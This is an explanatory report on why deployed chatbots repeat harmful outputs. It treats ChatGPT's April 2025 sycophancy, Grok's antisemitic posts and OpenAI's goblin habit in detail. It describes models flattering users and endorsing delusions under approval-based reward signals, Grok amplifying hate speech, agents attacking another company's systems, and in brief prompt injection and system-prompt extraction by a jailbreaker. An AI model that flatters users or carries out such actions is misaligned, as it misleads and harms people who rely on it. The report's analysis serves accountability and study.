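# Repeated harmful outputs from deployed chatbots: causes and accountability

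## How a chatbot's answer is produced and where faults enter

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, run on large language models, statistical models of text that generate an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. Any of them will sometimes give a harmful, conspiratorial or strange answer, usually to one person on one occasion. Several times, however, a chatbot has given the same kind of bad answer to many people within days. In April 2025, ChatGPT began to flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In May 2025, Grok, which answers users on the social network X, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and in July it posted antisemitic messages.

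Who should answer for repeated harmful outputs depends largely on which part of the system failed. A company that trained its model on the wrong signals has to fix different things and answer different questions from a company whose employee added a line of instructions without permission. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces an answer.

### From training text to a finished answer

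When someone asks a chatbot, "My landlord has kept my deposit. What can I do?", most of what shapes the reply happened months earlier. In *pretraining*, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, through the model and adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI capabilities and risks. Developers filter out duplicates and harmful material beforehand, but what the filters miss can resurface in answers. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of responding.

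A chatbot's manner of answering comes from *post-training*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the base model further on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them and updates the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI uses several kinds of score at once, called *reward signals*, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval. Their relative weight shapes the final behaviour, and by the company's early assessment, a shift in that balance led to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. The resulting habits are not written down anywhere but spread across the weights, so an engineer cannot look one up and delete it like a line of code.

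The model receives the landlord question along with other text, because the user is talking to a system that includes more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, assembles the *context*, which is everything the model processes before it answers. The context begins with the *system prompt*, instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It may also include stored memory (for example, that this user rents a flat in Leeds), retrieved web pages or social-media posts, and the conversation so far. The model can treat a hostile sentence in a retrieved page as an instruction, which engineers call a prompt injection.

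Missing context can do as much damage as hostile context. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that was meant to clear the model's older reasoning from a session once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Product settings also affect the answer at this stage. A user may pick a personality, which adds text to the system prompt, or the company may set how long the model reasons before it replies.

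The system then generates the reply one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, so two people who send the same question can get different answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the draw is typically limited to the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 0.99 or 0.999. A postmortem is a developer's published account of what failed, why, and what it changed, and this one covers faults in the systems that serve the model to users. In late August 2025, although the model had not been retrained, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so a user who had asked in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the reply.

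Finally, an output filter may check the finished text for categories of harmful content that the developer chose in advance, and block it if it finds any. A reply that tells the tenant he is brilliant and should stop paying rent at once may not fit any of these categories, in which case the filter won't block it.

### One bad answer and ten thousand

A chatbot draws tokens at random, so it can produce an odd answer by chance alone. Here, an output is *repeated* when the same kind of answer appears in many separate conversations and has a single cause, even if the wording differs. Many screenshots of similar answers do not establish repetition, since thousands of users may have copied one provocative prompt from each other, in which case the common element came from the users. Comparing the rate of such answers with an earlier rate gives better evidence. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*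 (2026) reports that when staff suspected ChatGPT had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, they counted and found that use of the word had risen by 175% after the launch of the GPT-5.1 model.

An invented example shows why developers release faults that they would have fixed had they seen them. Suppose a fault spoils 1 answer in 10,000, and the chatbot gives 100 million answers a day. That makes 10,000 bad answers daily. Suppose also that the developer tested the chatbot before release with 1,000 prompts, one answer to each. The chance that all 1,000 answers came out clean is

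$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.905,$$

so the test misses the fault about 90% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it even once, the developer would need about 30,000 prompts, and a checker that recognises the bad answer as bad.

The hypothetical volume is modest. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If each message received one answer, the same fault would spoil about 250,000 answers a day. The hypothetical test, however, is about the usual size. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic.

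The *elicitation probability* of a query is the share of sampled answers to it that show the behaviour in question. It varies greatly from query to query, which an average rate hides. A fault rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt carries the same small risk, or that one prompt in 10,000 triggers the fault every time. Drawing a hundred answers to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly expose the evenly spread fault, since about ten bad answers would be expected. The test would still miss the concentrated fault nine times in ten, because the triggering prompt is probably not in the set.

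Jones and colleagues try to predict the risk from rarer, worse queries by extrapolating from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. For requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is useful, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that the developer already knows which behaviour to look for. The second assumption did not hold in the goblin case, because nobody was looking for that behaviour.

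### Four kinds of cause

Once an output is known to repeat, its cause can fall under one or more of these headings:

- A *training fault* is an unintended behaviour stored in the model's weights because of its data or reward signals.
- A *configuration change* is an edit to the system prompt, code, retrieval or settings around a model whose weights stay the same.
- *Tampering* is a deliberate, unauthorised attempt to change what a chatbot says, by an insider or an outsider.
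- A *design choice* is a behaviour that the developer knowingly permitted or built, whether or not it foresaw the harm.

The headings "training fault" and "configuration change" refer to a place in the system, while "tampering" refers to intent and a lack of authority. Tampering can affect any layer. A stranger can plant false text where a developer will collect training data, or write a post that the chatbot will retrieve, and an employee can rewrite the system prompt without approval. The employee's edit is both tampering and a configuration change, and comparing the old and new prompts would not show whether a manager had approved it.

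*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) first divides human-made faults into malicious and non-malicious ones, and counts administrators who exceed their rights as intruders. It then divides non-malicious faults into mistakes, which people make unawares, and bad decisions, which they make deliberately. A harmful design choice is a bad decision in this sense. Bad decisions made during development generally come from trade-offs for performance, convenience or cost, and people often recognise them as faults only after the system has misbehaved.

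Avižienis and colleagues add that an attack usually needs an existing vulnerability, which may stem from a decision to save money on protection. A company that proves sabotage therefore still has to explain why one person could change the prompt without review, or why the chatbot followed instructions in a stranger's post.

An incident can fall under more than one category even when there is no attacker. The complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 had three causes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program look frozen. This was a design choice carried out through a setting. The memory bug of 26 March was a configuration change that went wrong. On 16 April the company added a line to the system prompt setting a length limit, which worked as intended but also made the code worse. In *Incident Analysis for AI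 Agents*, one of several published schemes for classifying incidents, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) likewise expect a chain of causes and warn that the boundaries between their categories can be unclear.

### Signs that tell the causes apart

A chatbot's output rarely shows whether someone intended the fault. Establishing intent requires access logs, approvals and internal messages, which the company holds. As Grok's replies in May 2025 illustrate, a chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. The layer at fault is easier to identify than intent, and four kinds of observation help to identify it.

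Outsiders can observe how suddenly a fault appears. xAI, the company behind Grok, dated the antisemitic posts of July 2025 to a code update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and its staff noticed bad replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours, according to the company statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Such an abrupt start suggests that someone made a change to the system. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, by contrast, increased over several model versions and originated in training.

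The timing of a fault does not reliably show whether it came from training or configuration. A training fault can appear suddenly, because new weights are released on a particular day. This happened when OpenAI rolled out the flattering version of its GPT-4o model between 24 and 25 April 2025. Configuration faults can also grow over time. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. To users, the model seemed to be getting worse at random. Anthropic's engineers were slow to connect the complaints with a change that looked ordinary, partly because privacy controls limited which conversations they could open.

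A fault in a model's weights should appear wherever the model runs, but a fault in one product's prompt should affect only that product. In April 2026, three of Anthropic's products had deteriorated while its API, through which other companies' software calls the same models, had not, which placed the fault in the products. Outsiders with API access can attempt the same comparison. Ezell and colleagues note that API use may involve no system prompt, so the comparison removes much of the product at once.

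A habit learned in training may need a particular prompt to bring it out. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI found that a reward signal had trained this habit into the weights, though anyone who saw only those two figures would have blamed the Nerdy prompt. A fault on the API doesn't prove that the weights are bad, either. The misrouting of August 2025 hit Anthropic's API, but it never affected more than 0.18% of requests to the same model on Amazon's cloud service.

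If deleting a line from the system prompt stops a behaviour, the line probably contributed to it. Stopping the behaviour by adding a line is much weaker evidence about the cause, because an instruction can suppress a habit that the weights still contain. OpenAI added an instruction against mentions of goblins to Codex, its programming tool, for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before the company found the source of the habit. It also published a command that let users remove the instruction. In July 2025, xAI edited its prompt as a stopgap when its Grok 4 model kept looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering. The company stated that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

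A *rollback* returns a service to an earlier version of its model or configuration. If the behaviour stops, something in the newer version contributed to it, but a rollback often removes many changes at once. Overlapping remedies also make it hard to tell what worked. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April 2025 and began restoring the old model on the Monday, so outsiders had little chance of judging the effect of the prompt edit. Sometimes a rollback is only a precaution. In September 2025, Anthropic undid one change for Sonnet 4 although it had not been able to reproduce the bug on that model.

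**Ablation** means removing one component at a time to see which one produces the behaviour. Of the four methods, it is the closest to an experiment. Anthropic did this with the lines of Claude Code's system prompt. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered two models' scores by 3%, and the company withdrew it. Weeks of testing before release had found no harm from that line because the earlier evaluations were narrower. An ablation can detect only what its evaluation measures. It also needs many runs, since some faults appear on one request and not on the next, even with the same prompt. And if either of two lines is enough to cause the behaviour, removing one of them changes nothing. The equivalent test for a training fault would be to retrain the model without the suspect signal, so OpenAI instead compared reward scores for answers with and without goblins.

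xAI's ablations after the July posts picked out three lines of instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. One of them told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Under a friendly post that line is harmless. Under a hateful one, by xAI's account, it led Grok to reinforce the hate speech already in the thread. The behaviour needed the line and the thread together, along with a model that would carry the one into the other, and changing any of them might have prevented it. Ablation can establish that much. To go on and call the prompt line *the* cause is partly a judgement about which component xAI ought to have controlled, and no test of the software settles that.

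## ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". By Sunday he was calling the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). OpenAI edited the system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

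Many of the replies users posted were comic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one person mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Another proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan genius, credited the user with thinking through production, safety and marketing, and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Other replies were more worrying. VentureBeat (2025) described a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and was praised for clarity and self-trust, and another who received what the user called an "open endorsement" of ideas related to terrorism.

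These people were mostly trying to provoke the chatbot, so OpenAI's admission is better evidence of a general fault. The company could see its traffic, and it conceded that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", but it did not say how often this happened.

### A wrong diagnosis

Outsiders first blamed the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI encouraged this view when he wrote that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had since found a fix. Willison (2025) then compared copies of the old and new prompts, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt contained the line "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one told the model to be direct and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison concluded that the old line had caused the flattery.

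The line in the old system prompt had not caused the flattery, as OpenAI later confirmed. Other observers noticed that the line had been in the prompt since long before the flattery began, so it could not by itself explain the change. It could have made a newly flattering model worse, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports a test of that. OpenAI used the new prompt as a stopgap while it replaced the model. Willison added a correction and said he wished OpenAI would publish its system prompts, as Anthropic does, so that nobody had to trick the chatbot into revealing them.

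### The cause OpenAI gave

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and covered the cause in two sentences, saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison called this post "relatively thin". He compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good outage postmortem.

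In that second account, OpenAI described an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made the flattery worse in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an early assessment.

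An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to judge a weak business plan, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback. The flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. If feedback carries a share $w$ of the total weight, the combined scores are

$$\text{honest} = 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w = 0.8 - 0.4w,$$
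$$\text{flattering} = 0.5(1-w) + 0.8w = 0.5 + 0.3w.$$

The flattering reply scores higher once $0.5 + 0.3w > 0.8 - 0.4w$, which means $w > 3/7$, or about 43%. At a weight of 40%, training still favours the honest reply, 0.64 to 0.62, but at 50% it favours the flattering one, 0.65 to 0.60. This can happen even if both signals are accurate, since users do prefer the flattering reply.

The same example shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together. Suppose feedback starts at 30% of the weight and one team raises it to 40%. A second team changes something else, perhaps the training data, and as a side effect raises the flattering reply's score on the primary signal from 0.5 to 0.6.

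| Version | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Feedback raised to 40% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Side effect on the primary signal | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Both changes | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Each change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, if only just. With both, the order flips.

Real training adjusts the probabilities of many possible answers, and the feedback weight at which flattery wins differs from question to question. A weight of 20% is enough to cancel the honest reply's lead when that lead is only 0.1 on the primary signal. Flattery would therefore probably spread first on questions where the primary signal scores a good answer only slightly above a pleasing one. These seem more likely to be questions of taste or personal judgement than of arithmetic.

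Nobody outside OpenAI can replace the invented numbers with real ones, because the company did not disclose the weights or say what its primary signal measured. Neither post reports a test in which engineers retrained the model without the thumbs data. The posts also differ on whether using this data was new. The first describes feedback from the thumbs buttons as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second describes it as an addition made in this update. Willison was surprised that the company had not used the data this way before. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other form.

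Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that the company had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked. Both posts describe an error in the same direction. It remains unknown how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes.

### Why the tests let it through

OpenAI had four kinds of checks before a launch. Its offline evaluations, which run fixed sets of prompts through a model, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch tested mostly for harm done by malicious users, not for problems with ordinary requests such as asking for an opinion.

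OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The test users seemed to like it. OpenAI judged these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had trained the model partly to win approval, then took approval as evidence that the model was good. A flattering model should do well on such a test, so a good result could not rule out flattery.

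In the fourth check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff spend time talking to each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their concerns against favorable metrics, and it chose to launch the model. A week later, it called that decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, describe more internal disagreement over the update than OpenAI's post does. The update, known internally as HH, was one of a handful of finalists. It stood out in A/B testing because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss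 the sycophancy. OpenAI's post says that hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The two accounts are consistent if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests, though that is a generous reading. If staff were using the word before the launch, "what we missed" is an odd description of the problem, because colleagues had named it and managers had overruled them. On either account the flattery was a training fault, because nobody set out to produce it. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, confirmed this in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. The release, however, was a decision, and OpenAI accepted responsibility for it as a company without saying who had made it.

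### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the restored model's behaviour as "more balanced", which was presumably true compared with HH. But Altman had complained on 27 April about "the last couple of" updates, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those improvements by going back further. GPT-4o remained the default until August and later figured in wrongful-death suits against the company.

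If GG was already too flattering, the reward signal that OpenAI first added in HH cannot be the whole explanation, as the company's account suggests. Part of the cause must lie in earlier updates, or in an earlier use of feedback that the company has not described. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders were already receiving emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Returning to GG could undo only what HH had added, so any flattery already in GG would remain.

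### Which promises OpenAI kept

The two posts contain a long list of promises. The main ones were to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, and improve its other offline and A/B tests;
- treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give hands-on testers more say and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release;
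- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations;
- put more weight on long-term satisfaction and offer several default personalities.

OpenAI kept the first of these promises within months. In August 2025 it released a new default model, GPT-5, along with a system card, a developer's report on a model's testing and safety. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, so training now directly discouraged flattery. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

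Those are large improvements, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so a reader cannot tell whether sycophancy fell from one answer in three or from one in three hundred. A model trained against a grader may also learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader can detect. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, had raised a similar worry in April. He wrote that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and that later systems would flatter more skilfully.

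OpenAI then shifted its published measurements to related subjects. In October 2025 it created an evaluation for emotional reliance, and in the system card for GPT-5.1 it reported that its standard review before release now covered both unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. These tests address more serious harms than undeserved praise, but they don't replace a measure of flattery. The safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, include no sycophancy score. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that took over ChatGPT in August, doesn't list one either. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders cannot compare these models with the score it published for GPT-5.

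In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger Zvi complained that the mental-health measures in a sibling model's card cover only whether an answer violated policy. A reply can tell users what they want to hear without breaking any safety policy.

OpenAI's promise about blocking launches is harder to judge, and the August 2026 release casts the most doubt on it. One of OpenAI's tests simulates long, deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.7%, while the new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, a statistically significant fall that tripled the share of messages breaking the rules. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

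In May 2025 OpenAI had promised that a bad result on a proxy measurement, or a qualitative warning sign, would be enough to stop a launch, however well the model did in A/B tests. In this case a proxy measurement looked bad and an online experiment looked good, and OpenAI again went with the online experiment. In its favour, it looked online for harmful answers this time, whereas in April 2025 it had looked for satisfied users. The proxy test is also adversarial by design, the new model did better on it than the May version of its predecessor (85.2%), and a standard self-harm test showed no significant change. OpenAI also published the bad result. Still, the 2025 commitment would have led readers to expect more than a promise to keep monitoring.

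OpenAI has since introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). But it did so because Astra could carry out cyberattacks, and after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems, so the evaluations are weak evidence that the company now blocks releases over a chatbot's manner.

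OpenAI's record on announcements is better. When it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after launch, it announced the changes, called them subtle and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. A user who quoted the notice in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* was already complaining that "Great question!" had begun to appear in answers where it hadn't before. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI admitted GPT-5.3 Instant's answers in Korean and Japanese could still sound stilted. Users can also choose between personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".

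OpenAI's remaining promises are too vague to check. It promised volunteers early access only "in some cases", and outsiders cannot see how much weight it now gives to long-term satisfaction.

### User approval as a cause

The theory behind OpenAI's explanation predates ChatGPT. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate them instead of giving better answers. People rate an answer immediately, often before they can know whether it was right. If they tend to reward agreement, training will make agreement more common, without any intention on the model's part.

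A researcher had identified the risk by 2021, and Anthropic built a test for it in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some experts were therefore astounded that OpenAI had no such test in April 2025. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI, pointed out that other companies' models, including Microsoft's Copilot, have the same problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes could bring small improvements, but that for a full remedy developers would have to change how they build and train models.

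The selection of HH is some evidence for the theory. Several versions had scored well on intelligence and safety, and users preferred the one that flattered them. But this was a single comparison, OpenAI has not published the figures, and the versions differed in other ways. It is also unclear why users complained about HH almost as soon as everyone had it. Perhaps the people who complain on social media differ from the average tester. Or perhaps praise is pleasant at first but grates with repetition, especially once people see from others' screenshots that HH calls every idea genius. A longer A/B test might have caught the problem, but only if the second explanation is right.

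Return visits are also a doubtful measure of whether a chatbot is good for someone. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more.

The commercial pressure continued after the incident. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt as if they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company under this pressure can penalise flattery in training and still choose the version people return to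 most from those that pass.

Independent measurement could act as a counterweight. Within days of the rollback, VentureBeat pointed readers to syco-bench, a test by the developer Tim Duffy that compares sycophancy across models. Outsiders can run such a test on any model they can access, but ChatGPT's users could use HH for less than a week.

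## ChatGPT's goblins and how trained habits spread

From late 2025, ChatGPT used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors more and more often. The habit was harmless, at worst irritating users, but its cause is unusually well documented. OpenAI had attributed the chatbot's flattery in April 2025 to a mix of changes but published no measurement of any one of them. A year later, it traced the goblins to a single reward signal and published figures on how that signal had scored answers. It also found that the habit had spread beyond the personality setting in which the company had rewarded it. A harmful habit might spread in the same way, and several research groups have tested how easily that happens.

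### A reward for being nerdy

OpenAI first measured how often its model mentioned goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model talked to them in an oddly familiar way, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked staff to include both words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI did not find alarming at the time. OpenAI allows that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that by April 2026 some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year.

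GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026, and this time staff sorted the mentions by personality setting. The "Nerdy" setting added a prompt asking for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who undercuts pretension through playful language. Its 66.7% of the goblin mentions came from 2.5% of the responses, and comparing that rate with the rate elsewhere gives

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

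A Nerdy response was about 78 times as likely to supply a goblin mention as any other response. (Strictly, this compares the average number of mentions per response, since one answer can contain several.)

The prompt alone might explain a ratio like that, because it asks for whimsy. OpenAI suspected training because the mentions kept growing from one model to the next. Its staff used Codex to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

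If the reward signal were unrelated to goblins, it would favour them in roughly half the datasets, so 76.2% looks like a real preference. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI did not publish. The figure could mean 16 out of 21 or 381 out of 500. OpenAI also did not publish the size of the scoring advantage. The comparison can't show whether the signal rewarded the word itself or playful answers in which the word was common, though training would make goblins more frequent in either case.

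The remaining third of the mentions came from outside the Nerdy setting, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In an invented example, mentions might rise from 2 to 10 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.02 to 0.1 without it, a fivefold increase in each case. So the habit can spread to answers without the prompt even while a 78-fold gap remains between the two rates.

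OpenAI said the evidence suggests that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. It did not report retraining the model without the reward signal, which would have confirmed or ruled out this explanation. But the evidence it examined from the reward, the training samples and the live traffic all supported it.

### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI describes the spread as a loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
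2. Some of the answers that earn the reward contain a distinctive word.
3. The model produces that word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Engineers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished responses.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the word.

After the fourth step, the habit can persist without the reward, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce whatever is in its examples, including an incidental use of the word "goblin". If the engineers left the Nerdy prompt out of the reused examples, the model would have learned the word as part of its usual style. OpenAI does not specify whether they did.

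OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, which removed its prompt but left the model's weights unchanged. If all Nerdy users had moved to settings with the ordinary rate of goblin mentions, total mentions would have fallen to about 34% of their earlier level. OpenAI's traffic data show a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking at that point.

GPT-5.5, released in late April, never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. It was trained before the diagnosis. When staff searched its supervised fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it made both changes, it could not tell from a goblin-free successor which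 one had mattered more.

### The ban in the public code

Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI released the model anyway, with an instruction that appeared twice in the same prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature that was not plainly relevant to the user's request. Anybody could read the instruction because OpenAI had published Codex's code. A post on Reddit's ChatGPT forum pointed it out, according to *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while* (Kerns, 2026), and Willison (2026) copied the wording to his blog on 28 April.

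Readers quickly worked out what the ban was for. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes how Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched his own chat logs and found that an agent built on GPT-5.5 had used "goblin" several times in a day, apparently to mean something like "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons". Others suspected a publicity stunt, which Pash denied. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions that night, but published its full explanation the next day. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) infers that public attention prompted the post. That is a plausible explanation for the timing, though OpenAI had first connected the goblins to the Nerdy setting well before anyone outside the company read the ban.

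Because the Codex prompt was public, outsiders guessed better about the goblins than they had about the flattery. They correctly inferred that the company was suppressing a habit the model already had, but they could not have found the reward signal without access to the training runs.

### Goblins in a controlled experiment

OpenAI's explanation rests on its own records of one sequence of models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the problem in two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned each model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were answers to varied questions, and every answer included the word "goblin". Every example in a run also had the same system prompt. They then asked new questions under that prompt and others to see whether the habit appeared only under the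 prompt used in training. They used 15 system prompts, four habits and two models, which produced 120 fine-tuned models.

The spread varied widely with the training prompt. When it was the bland "You are a helpful assistant", goblins turned up almost everywhere:

| Model and training method | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
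| Qwen3-4B, with penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty is a remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose. They add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the new examples} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{old model} \,\|\, \text{new model}).$$

The second term compares the two models' answers when there is no special system prompt. It is zero if they assign the same probabilities to every answer, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The model can therefore learn to mention goblins under the training prompt, but the second term penalizes changes to how it answers by default.

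The habit spread less when the training prompt was distinctive. The researchers averaged each model's internal activity under a given prompt and measured its distance from the model's default. A greater distance before training correlated with less spread afterwards, at 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which sounds much like Nerdy, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts.

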